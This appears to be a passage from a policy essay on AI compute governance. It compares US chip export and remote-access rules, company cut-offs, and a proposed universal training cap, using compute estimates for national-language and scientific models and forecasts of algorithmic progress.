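Operators had little time to prepare for the November rule, which changed a legal position that had lasted 17 years. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the bureau assured bona fide data-centre operators that they could go on using the chips they already had "until further notice". The bureau filed the new rule on 16 November, put it into force three days later, and invited comments only afterwards. Data centres that already served covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

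The rule had immediate commercial effects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, that amount would rent about 240,000 H100s for three years. The total probably includes both training and inference capacity, but it does not separate them.

SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may move their training home and run inference overseas. If they do, the rule will have caused the division of labour that Heim and Egan warned of, in which ordinary work goes abroad and frees domestic chips for training. That would run counter to the rule's aim of hindering training, though Chinese laboratories would still have less total computing than before.

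Other governments may add their own restrictions. Washington has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, so a cautious host country could turn away Chinese-owned customers whom the rule permits. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures.

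### Refusals and cut-offs by companies

AI companies may refuse customers whom the law would let them serve. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking requests to its models from countries it does not support, including China. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. That policy bars a clinic in Thailand that belongs to a Chinese hospital group, however little computing the clinic uses and however harmless the purpose. The November rule is more lenient towards small users because it has a threshold.

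Excluded states other than China could use models hosted by Chinese companies instead, which makes a complete loss of service less likely. But those companies are short of chips, and the November rule makes it harder for them to rent more abroad, so a measure aimed at China also reduces what they can offer to everyone else.

The clearest recent case of a cut-off is Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Within days, Microsoft suspended the company's email, Teams accounts and access to its own data, although Nayara had paid for its licences and neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month. The suspension was short and involved office software, but an Indian company still lost an American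 supplier's service because of a European decision, not because the supplier had detected forbidden use.

In 2019, Adobe announced that it would close every Venezuelan account to comply with an American executive order, then reversed itself three weeks later after the US government gave it a licence. In both cases the supplier first interpreted the law cautiously, and ordinary customers had to wait while lawyers resolved the legal questions.

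The damage from a cut-off depends on what the customer can switch to. Nayara could move its email to an Indian provider. A ministry that loses a hosted chatbot can probably load an open-weight model on a few domestic servers within weeks. A company whose staff direct thousands of coding agents on a closed foreign model would have much more trouble, because it would need, at short notice, a comparable model, thousands of chips and engineers who know how to run them.

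### Models that developers keep back

Permitted customers may not get the best models either. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Six days earlier, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

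If nobody outside the laboratories can use the newest models, selective denial does less harm to a bank in an excluded state, because its foreign competitors don't have those models either. But the companies that own the models could still use them in their own research and perhaps in other businesses. An excluded state would then worry more about having no such company than about its banks.

The pauses also create uncertainty for anyone relying on hosted models. A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to release widely may offer it only to a few trusted customers, which are unlikely to include organisations in an excluded state.

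### Guaranteeing supply

A country that gave up large stocks of chips in return for cloud access would want assurance that the access would last. The simplest form is a contract with the cloud company. In April 2025, when European governments were worried about their dependence on American clouds, Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost in court. The backup is useful because Microsoft has data centres in Europe where another operator could run the code. It would not help an excluded state that rents chips abroad, because that state would lack the hardware to run the code.

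Governments could give the guarantee instead. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies share the benefits of frontier AI with other countries while preventing non-members from undercutting their safety rules. A treaty along these lines could protect banks and hospitals by exempting AI services for ordinary use from future sanctions, much as American sanctions usually exempt food and medicine. But banks have often refused to handle permitted sales of medicine to Iran because refusing was safer than checking. A credible exemption would have to protect suppliers from penalties when they served a listed user in good faith, so that continuing the service was safer than cutting it off.

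Several suppliers could also promise to take over if one of them stopped serving a customer, as in some guarantees for nuclear fuel. American and Chinese hosts would be the obvious pair, since a country that quarrels with one can often still deal with the other. Each would need spare chips to take on the other's customers, and China has few. The arrangement would not help a country that both had cut off.

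All these guarantees conflict with the reason for preferring cloud access, which is that the provider can stop it. The two sides could narrow the conflict by agreeing that a provider may stop only forbidden training, that an outside panel settles disputes, and that inference continues in the meantime. This is technically feasible, since a provider can end one job and leave the customer's others running. But the denying states would have to keep serving the excluded state during a crisis, perhaps one in which they suspect it of training a dangerous model on chips at home, and the excluded state would have good reason to doubt that they would do so.

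A promise of continued access to foreign clouds and AI services is easier to believe under a universal cap, because inspectors already monitor the data centres and the host has less reason to fear what a foreign customer is doing. A member could still cut off another over an unrelated dispute, as the European Union's sanctions on Nayara show, so a treaty would need to forbid that explicitly.

An excluded state would be safest with a small reserve of chips at home and the rest of its computing abroad. The 460 H100s that cover light use by ten million workers could instead give 100,000 people in hospitals, payment systems and ministries a million tokens a day each. The country would need many years to finish a frontier run on so few chips, so the denying states would risk little by selling them, unless they wanted a limit as low as the MIRI draft's. In a cut-off, the country would still lose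 access to the 46,000 chips abroad, which are 99% of its AI computing, so suppliers could use the threat of one to get their way on other matters.

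## Training national-language and specialised models

Countries can use AI made elsewhere through downloaded models and foreign clouds, but many governments also want to adapt those models or build their own. Portugal launched a model for European Portuguese in July 2026 (Jungco, *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*, 2026), and India launched its Chariot-1 models in November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Most of this work is mid-scale training well below the frontier, the kind a training-only restriction is meant to allow. A limit of 10^25 operations would allow nearly all of it, but a limit of 10^24 would ban some of the best-known projects.

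### From light fine-tuning to training from scratch

Light fine-tuning is the way to change a model that takes the least compute. It leaves the original parameters as they are and trains a small set of added ones, so the software doesn't have to work out how each original parameter should change. This saves about two of the usual six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model this way on 100 million tokens of new text takes about 4 × 7 billion × 100 million, or 2.8 × 10^18, operations, which one H100 could do in two hours at 40% utilisation.

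Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used this method to add Welsh and British cultural knowledge to Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model with 12 billion active parameters. The run needed only eight H200s and used about 712 million tokens, which even by the full formula means at most 5 × 10^19 operations.

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens this way takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, or 18 hours on sixteen H100s. *SEA-LION* (2025), a paper on models for Southeast Asian languages, puts all the post-training of a nine-billion-parameter model at about 1,350 chip-hours, or a week on eight H100s.

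Continued pre-training gives an existing model hundreds of billions of further tokens, often in a language it handles badly. At 300 billion tokens, the seven-billion-parameter model needs 1.3 × 10^22 operations, or 23 days on sixteen H100s, and crosses the line at which the MIRI draft agreement would start monitoring. Real projects fall on both sides of that line:

- SEA-LION v4.8, from Singapore, is below it. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes training two Nemotron models, with 3 billion and 12 billion active parameters, on 150 billion and 33.5 billion tokens. Each run took about 2.5 × 10^21 operations and kept 32 H200s busy for five to eight days.
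- Gnani-Evon, from India, is above it. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, started from the smaller Nemotron model and used 1.27 trillion tokens, mainly in English and Indian languages. Their figures for operations per token imply a total of about 3 × 10^22, or five and a half days on 256 H200s.

Training a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch, starting with random parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^23 operations. This would take more than three years on sixteen H100s, or 40 days on the 460 H100s that could serve ten million light users.

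Models trained from scratch vary widely in size. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model, mentions another Tamil model with 653 million parameters and only 4 billion training tokens. By the formula, its training took 1.6 × 10^19 operations, less than the upper estimate for Jupiter-N's light fine-tuning. Switzerland's Apertus is at the other end of the range, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10^24 in *Apertus* (2025). The main run took about six million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips.

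### Which projects a cap would stop

Most national models trained from scratch are smaller than Apertus. Germany's Soofi S, described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), has 3.2 billion active parameters and was trained on 26.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^23 operations. The 22-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM, a model for the European Union's languages, took about as many. TildeOpen, a Latvian company's model for smaller European languages, has 30 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10^23 operations.

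India's Sarvam AI built two models from scratch. Sarvam 30B has 2.4 billion active parameters. It was trained on 16 trillion tokens, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). Sarvam 105B has about 10 billion active parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Its token count of 12 trillion is less certain because it comes only from a summary on the aggregator daily.dev.

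Falcon 180B, from the United Arab Emirates, was an early attempt at a much larger scale, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. Huawei's Pangu Ultra has 135 billion parameters and was trained on 13.2 trillion tokens.

Some scientific models are just as large. ESM3, which designs proteins, has 98 billion parameters, and its developers put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 operations. Evo 2, which reads and writes DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which takes about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

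The table compares these models with the five thresholds from 10^22 to 10^26. The last column shows how the MIRI draft's rules would apply to a new run of the same size.

| Model | Type of training | Operations | Thresholds passed | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter-N | Light fine-tuning | At most 5 × 10^19 | None | Free |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | Continued pre-training | 2.5 × 10^21 | None | Free |
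| Gnani-Evon | Continued pre-training | 3 × 10^22 | 10^22 | Monitored |
| Sarvam 30B | From scratch | 2.3 × 10^23 | 10^22, 10^23 | Monitored |
| TildeOpen | From scratch | 3.6 × 10^23 | 10^22, 10^23 | Monitored |
| Soofi S | From scratch | 5 × 10^23 | 10^22, 10^23 | Monitored |
| EuroLLM 22B | From scratch | 5 × 10^23 | 10^22, 10^23 | Monitored |
| Sarvam 105B | From scratch | 7 × 10^23 | 10^22, 10^23 | Monitored |
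| ESM3 | From scratch | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^22 to 10^24 | Banned unless exempt |
| Evo 2 | From scratch | 2.2 × 10^24 | 10^22 to 10^24 | Banned unless exempt |
| Falcon 180B | From scratch | 3.8 × 10^24 | 10^22 to 10^24 | Banned unless exempt |
| Apertus 70B | From scratch | 6.7 × 10^24 | 10^22 to 10^24 | Banned unless exempt |
| Pangu Ultra | From scratch | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^22 to 10^25 | Banned unless exempt |

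A ban at 10^26 would stop none of these 13 projects, and a ban at 10^25 would stop only Pangu Ultra. At 10^24 it would stop five, and at 10^23 it would stop ten, including every national model in the table that was built from scratch. Supporters' claim that a cap would spare national models therefore holds only at the higher limits.

AI Singapore's training runs were small enough to need no approval under the draft, but its 32 H200s would have to be kept at a monitored site because they are twice the largest cluster the draft allows elsewhere.

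The lower limits might become less restrictive as training methods improve, at least where research on those methods stays legal. Soofi S, released ten months after Apertus, scored 85.3 on a set of German tests, compared with 79.4 for Apertus, and used only about a thirteenth as much training compute. Part of the difference is that Apertus was trained on more than 1,800 languages. Soofi S was also trained on a lot of text generated by other models, so its compute total leaves out some of the compute behind its abilities.

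### Whether national models perform better

Adaptation helps most where the original model is weak. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests that native speakers helped to write, the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model scored 56 in Tamil, up from 22 for the Nemotron model it started from. Its Burmese score rose from 5 to 31, a big gain but still a poor result. In Indonesian, which Nemotron already handled well, the score rose only from 71 to 73. AI Singapore compared its models with the Nemotron models, so the scores do not show whether SEA-LION beats the strongest general models.

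The Welsh results are less certain. Jupiter-N answered nine more questions correctly than its base model on a 50-question test, and 21 more on a 400-question test. Only about 6% of its training tokens came from the Welsh datasets.

For a major language such as German, a good general model may already be better than a specialised one. Soofi S has the same design as a Nemotron model, so Droste and colleagues could measure how much their training data helped. The data raised the average German score by 4.6 points without lowering the English one. But Qwen3.5, a general model from Alibaba with about as many active parameters, scored 87.6 in German, 2.3 points above Soofi S. The two tied on a test drawn from German exams, including the driving test. Soofi S may have had an advantage, because its training data included reworded practice questions from 25 standard tests.

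The Indian results are similar. Gnani-Evon gained 5.2 points on tests in Indian languages and lost 1.7 in English, and Raj and colleagues report that larger open models still score higher in both. Their experimental version gained 14.6 points in Indian languages but lost 5.4 in English.

If general models keep improving, a country that can download new ones may do better to wait than to train its own. Waiting is reasonable for a state excluded under selective denial, as long as publishers abroad keep releasing models. It fails under a universal cap, because a general model that is much better at Burmese may never arrive. Adapting existing models would then matter more, but the cap would restrict that too.

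Adapting a model can also reduce the computing needed to run it. The original Nemotron model splits words in eight Indian languages into an average of 3.5 tokens. Raj and colleagues reduced this to 2.2 by adding 32,000 entries to its vocabulary. The same chips could therefore process about 1.6 times as much text. If ten million light users worked in these languages, within about ten weeks the saving would equal the computing spent on continued pre-training. AI Singapore kept the original vocabulary, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION vocabulary.

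Saving hardware may be the best practical reason for an excluded state short of chips to train models. If adaptation were banned, the state would need more hardware to do the same everyday work.

### Law, culture, skills and control

Governments also have reasons that test scores don't capture, some of them legal. South Korea's network-separation rules keep many regulated organisations from using outside AI services. International Business Times' *Korea's First Sovereign AI Appliance Ships* (2026) describes a server that combines a Korean chip with a Korean model and lets these organisations use generative AI legally on their own premises. An imported open-weight model on a local server might meet the same rules.

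Rules about training data are harder to meet with an imported model. Apertus's developers trained it only on openly available text and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI use, even from older collections. Nobody can reliably remove such material from a finished model, so a government that insists on these rules needs a model trained from scratch under them. But one such model could serve many countries.

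Cultural knowledge takes much less training. Drayson used about 1.4 million tokens of examples on British customs, and suggests that other countries could use the same method for their own languages and institutions. Developing engineering skills takes more training, because engineers who only adapt models do not learn to build one. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the company's team worked on everything from training data to the software that runs the models. A country's engineers could still learn much of this by training a small model, well below the compute threshold of any proposed ban.

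Control is probably the strongest motive for training these models. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) describes the aim as not being tied to any one supplier. The concern is realistic. *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of a new model to the United States, and Anthropic shut off some models for everyone because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals.

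Downloading an open-weight model removes the risk of a sudden cut-off but not all dependence. *CHERRY* (2026), a paper on Korean models, points out that a team adapting a foreign model still relies on the supplier's parameters, vocabulary and release schedule. Jupiter-N, SEA-LION v4.8 and Gnani-Evon, from three countries, all start from Nvidia's Nemotron models, and Soofi S copies a Nemotron design. If Nvidia stopped publishing Nemotron models, the existing versions would keep working, but all four teams would have to find another source for their next models.

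### Limits on adapting strong models

The MIRI draft separately limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, which hardly affects small models. Within that limit, a model with 3 billion active parameters could be trained on 5.6 trillion more tokens, over four times what Gnani-Evon used, compared with only 160 billion for Kimi K3.

AI Singapore built an earlier SEA-LION model by training a version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma on about 500 billion tokens, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). That took about 8 × 10^22 operations, just under the draft's limit. Training Kimi K3 on the same amount of text would take three times the limit. A country that wanted to adapt the strongest open model to its own language might therefore have to use less text or choose a weaker model.

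How much training a project can do also depends on whether it counts as adaptation. In 2025 the Chilean-led Latam-GPT project planned a model with 50 billion parameters. The team could train a model of that size from scratch on 3.3 trillion tokens before reaching the ban. If it started from an existing model, it could use only about 330 billion.

The European Commission's limit is a third of the original training compute, which allows more adaptation of large models because the limit grows with the model. Scher and colleagues are stricter because further training of an already strong model may produce a more dangerous one, and the number of operations does not reveal whether a developer is teaching the model Burmese or hacking.

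Projects to build national-language models often train other skills too. About 84% of Jupiter-N's training tokens showed an agent using a computer's command line, and its score on a test of that skill rose from 43.6% to 52.7%. SEA-LION's data included code, mathematics and scientific reasoning. An exemption for "national-language models" would therefore also cover general improvements, unless inspectors checked the data and tested the resulting model.

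South Korea's plans are a harder case. Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end* reports that the government will train its existing national model further on cybersecurity data. The model is meant for defence, but one that finds weaknesses can also help an attacker. A training run the size of Jupiter-N's would be at most 1/200 of the draft's monitoring threshold, so a country could do a lot of this training without telling anyone.

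The same problem arises with biological models. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Training it on a billion letters of those genomes would take only 2.4 × 10^20 operations. An exemption for the original large run would have to take into account what others could later add with little compute.

### How approvals and exemptions might work

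The MIRI draft's exemptions for work that its technical body considers safe could cover ESM3 and Evo 2. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the body could also presume approval for a whole class of projects. A class for language adaptation might require an approved starting model, a minimum share of text in the target language, and tests for dangerous abilities before and after training. Open projects would find these requirements fairly easy to meet. The Apertus and Soofi teams have published or promised to publish their code and detailed accounts of their data, so inspectors could do much of their work from public records.

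Without such a class, waiting for permission could take longer than training. Raj and colleagues needed less than a week of computing for continued pre-training, but they also ran trials with different settings and rebuilt one stage of fine-tuning after finding a mistake in the data. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers in English on one reading test in Indian languages from 9% to 92%, because nothing in the training rewarded answering in the right language. They fixed this in an experimental version by adding such a reward. In a monitored run, developers might have to take corrections like these back to the inspectors.

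The need to have methods approved is another difficulty. The draft counts ways of building a model's vocabulary among the methods used to create frontier models, so the inspectors would have to approve the change that made Gnani-Evon cheaper to run. They would also have to approve the modified training method used to stop Apertus from reciting its training text word for word, even though that method was meant to protect authors and people's privacy.

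Governments that build models for the sake of control would have a more basic objection, which is that their models would no longer be independent of the United States and China. For any run above 10^22 operations, Scher and colleagues would let the technical body request copies of the model, including the finished one, and would have it share information about the run with both countries. Inspectors from either country could also refuse permission for the run. India or Switzerland might still accept these terms in exchange for a cap that binds everyone.

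### Finding the chips

Under selective denial, nobody needs permission to train a model, but the number of chips limits what they can train. Mid-scale projects need relatively few to finish in 90 days at 40% utilisation: about ten H100s for Gnani-Evon, 170 for Soofi S and 2,200 for Apertus. A customer with about 760 H100s, the threshold of the American remote-access rule, could train a model like Soofi S in 20 days but would need more than eight months for one like Apertus. A country with enough chips for light everyday use of AI could therefore train a modest national model by cutting back that use for a few weeks.

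The teams' own accounts suggest that they often train on publicly provided hardware. Sarvam AI trained both models in India on computing supplied by the government's IndiaAI Mission. PIB, the Indian government's press office, puts the financial and computing support for the company at about 2.5 billion rupees and says one aim is to reduce reliance on foreign AI. Apertus was trained on a Swiss national supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips.

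The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would by default have allowed India and Switzerland about 50,000 H100s each over several years, more than ten times as many as Apertus used at its peak. Singapore now needs American licences for new shipments of advanced chips, but AI Singapore started its most demanding training stage with 112 H200s. Even a strict chip quota could leave room for projects of this size if suppliers filled small orders and the government reserved some chips for training.

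Chinese developers face much tighter controls. DeepSeek's chief executive complained about the ban on chip shipments, while Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. Huawei had an obvious interest in showing that its chips were good enough. Still, a country that can make its own chips can train models much larger than most national ones despite the controls, whereas Portugal or Chile would depend on someone selling or renting them the hardware.

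## What a country loses over time without frontier training

A compute limit that spares today's national models may not spare them for long. The faster training methods improve, the sooner governments have to either accept stronger models or keep lowering the limit towards ordinary training.

### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed for a given ability as algorithms and data improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, 2024) gives the standard estimate, that the compute needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That was faster than progress in other kinds of software, although larger training runs improved language models even more. At threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10^24, in three years.

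More recent estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the fall at two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6-fold for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data.

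*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, gives the highest figures. It tracked the smallest training run that had so far reached each of a range of scores on an index of standard tests. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year at the median and about 60-fold on a weighted average, and the author's overall guess was 20-fold. A commenter on the post called the method unreliable because its results for different scores ranged from almost no progress to a fall of more than 19,000-fold. The commenter still expected the compute needed for one of the higher scores to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

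| Source of the rate | Fall per year | Compute needed after three years for a 10^26 model | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10^25 | 10 years |
| Ho | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10^23 | 2 years |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 1.3 × 10^22 | 18 months |

Which rate applies depends partly on the kind of restriction. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly later developers repeat what someone has already done. Later developers know the result is possible, and they can train on text that the first model wrote. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Under selective denial, frontier developers keep training new models, so fast catch-up could continue wherever the excluded state can access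 them. Under a universal cap, it would eventually end because nobody would be training a better model to copy.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give another reason to expect slower progress under a cap. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade and found that most of these helped only a little. The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. If much of the measured progress came from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale, part of that progress would stop when training runs stopped growing. The evidence for this is thin, because the largest model had only 29 million parameters and the experiments did not test better data or post-training.

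### Lowering the limit or letting models improve

Scher and colleagues accept that by the time their agreement took effect, a model trained with 10^24 operations might be much more capable than one trained with the same amount today. If training became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 within three years to keep the same abilities out of reach. That would ban new runs the size of Sarvam 30B, TildeOpen or Soofi S, all of which the draft would now allow with approval. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the limit would have to fall to 10^21, which would also ban continued pre-training on the scale used for SEA-LION v4.8.

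Lowering the limit as training methods improve is less harsh than it looks, because ordinary developers can use the better methods too. If the limit falls exactly as fast as the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a national team can always train a model as good as the best one allowed in the first year, but not a better one. Some teams would be worse off, because a leading company may keep a method secret, or the method may work well only in large runs. Methods for biology models may also improve more slowly than methods for language models, in which case a limit designed for language models would restrict biologists more each year for no good reason.

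Falling training requirements also affect people who only run models. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside a monitored site. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a single H100 could train after two and a half years what 16 can train now. Keeping the same protection would then mean registering nearly every server with an AI chip, including a hospital's. Barnett thinks controls on computing would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Cheaper hardware makes this worse. *Certified Safe* (2024) combines falling requirements with falling hardware prices and projects that training a model with the abilities implied by 10^26 operations, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028.

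Governments could instead let the limit move with the frontier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest model trained so far. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted two public models above 10^26 operations in April 2025 and forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Their median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest run stayed at 14 to 16 a year. These forecasts assume no ban, so they give a rough idea of how many projects a ban would stop. That number would grow every year under a fixed limit and stay about the same under a moving one.

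But a moving limit protects much less. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress, this means the effective training compute of the best permitted model would grow about 15-fold a year. Within about ten months, that model would match the ones that were just out of reach on the first day, so the rule only delays access to that level of capability. A moving limit also makes little sense under a universal cap. If nobody may train a larger model, the limit stays where it is until the members vote to raise it.

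*Training Compute Thresholds* also argues that stricter requirements should start at higher thresholds, because training compute is a crude guide to danger. The MIRI draft instead attaches the strictest possible requirement, a ban, to a threshold below those in current law. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody knows what scale is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Anyone less worried about extinction than they are will probably find the burden on ordinary developers hard to accept, particularly if the limit has to keep falling. The limit might not have to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach a given ability, though, since society may get better at defending itself against that ability.

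The draft's limits on research would slow the decline, but AI agents could do some of that research, and a training-only restriction leaves them running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI doing a growing share of AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress kept accelerating on its own in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model leaves out any shortage of training compute, which a cap would create, so it may exaggerate what agents could achieve under a cap.

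### Who benefits from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training, an idea adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to training data. The access effect is that more people can afford a given ability. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who still spends $1,000 gets a better program than before. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new ability first, and they have usually advanced further by the time others reach it.

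An excluded state that trains its own models can fall years behind the frontier. Suppose it can use a hundredth of the compute in a leading training run. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the state could reproduce a frontier model about four years late. If leading runs also kept growing fivefold a year and the state's supply of chips stayed the same, the lag would lengthen by nearly a year and a half every year. If the compute needed instead fell to a tenth each year, the lag would start at two years and lengthen by about eight months a year. Both calculations assume that the state learns new methods as soon as anyone else does. Pilz and colleagues doubt this, because leading developers now publish much less, and their methods spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and staff who change jobs.

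Downloading open-weight models currently cuts the lag to a few months. With or without them, the access effect means that selective denial only postpones each dangerous ability, while the performance effect keeps the excluded state's companies behind for as long as the denial lasts. Like AISI, Pilz and colleagues value the delay as time to prepare defences.

### What newer models are worth

Epoch AI has a simple model that helps to estimate what everyone would give up under a universal cap. Twice as many chips running the same model do twice as much work. More training also lets a model do the same work with less inference, which gives:

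output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)^c

Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, if the stock of chips doubles and developers double both training and inference, output rises fourfold. If training is capped, output only doubles. After three doublings of the chip stock, output would have grown 64-fold without the cap but 8-fold with it. The real loss would be smaller, because training can replace inference over only a few orders of magnitude, prices fall as output grows, and more training eventually stops helping with any given task.

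Experiments with people give much lower figures. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which more than 500 professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks. They took 6.3% less time for each tenfold increase in the model's training compute. If that relationship held over a wider range, people limited to a model trained with 10^24 operations would take about 22% longer than people using one trained with 10^27. The compute used in leading training runs grows fivefold a year, so using a model one year older would add about 5% to the time taken, not counting the effect of better algorithms.

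The same paper projects that AI could raise productivity by about 20% over the next decade if inference stays cheap. Spread evenly, that is 1.8% a year. An economy always one year behind would then be about 2% less productive than its rivals, and one three years behind would be about 5% less productive. This is a rough guide at best, since it assumes the gain depends only on how new the models are.

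The choice of model seems to matter more when the model does most of the work itself. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compares five open-weight models running as agents on the same tasks. GLM 5.2 produced work worth $74.19 per task on average, while the smaller Gemma 4 31B produced 44% less. Gemma also used 77% less energy, so a country short of electricity might still prefer it. These models differ in size and design as well as quality, so the comparison can't measure the loss from a year's delay, but it suggests that users of a weaker model can lose a good deal of output.

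### Skills, firms and bargaining power

An excluded state also loses things that testing its models would not reveal, such as engineering knowledge that comes only from large training runs. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A country that never does a large run has to guess which improvements will work, or hire people who have found out elsewhere.

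The country's companies may also stay behind commercially after their models catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that early leaders can build their models into products that customers already use, and can use early profits to grow until their costs are the lowest. A foreign bank that has rebuilt its software around one supplier's model has little reason to switch to an equally good one that arrives three years later.

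The loss of bargaining power is harder to measure, but the MIRI draft illustrates it. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council because they lead in AI. Scher and colleagues expect that other states might join if they have significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". A state that other governments had kept out of frontier training would have less of that leverage and would probably have to accept rules that others wrote.

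For most countries, which have no frontier developer, a ban on frontier training would remove an option they would probably never have used. Their main worry is whether they can still get foreign models. China would lose a great deal immediately. A few other countries with money and good engineers would lose the chance to become a third or fourth supplier, which would also leave everyone else with fewer suppliers to choose from.

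### Whether an older model is enough

Supporters of a training-only restriction can reply that most of the economic gain from AI comes from adoption, and that a year-old model is good enough for that. Companies still have to connect models to their records, retrain staff and reorganise work, and a newer model helps little with this. The huge differences in AI spending among Ramp's customers fit this view, since all of them can buy the same models.

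The trial with professionals offers some support too. People finished faster with newer models, but the quality of their work did not improve with each generation. Performance on many tasks also has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, as Pilz and colleagues note, so further progress on that task is worth almost nothing. The ministry's pension chatbot is probably a similar case.

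Waiting also saves money. If prices fall at the rate *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds, a country one year behind pays a fifth to a tenth of what the first users paid for the same test score. The newest model may also offer less of an advantage than it used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the top models is shrinking and competition is moving towards cost, reliability and usefulness.

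This argument for short delays is strong for work that people do with a model's help, but weaker for agents. In the same trial, the quality of what models produced on their own rose steadily with training compute, while only the work people did with a model's help stayed flat. An economy that hands more of its work to agents therefore loses more by using old ones.

The case is also weak where companies compete for a fixed prize. Pilz and colleagues give trading, law and entertainment as examples, since a small advantage can decide who wins. A bank in an excluded state could read loan applications well with last year's model and still lose money trading against banks that have this year's. Its fraud filter might also become less effective if fraudsters had newer models. A universal cap would mostly remove this problem.

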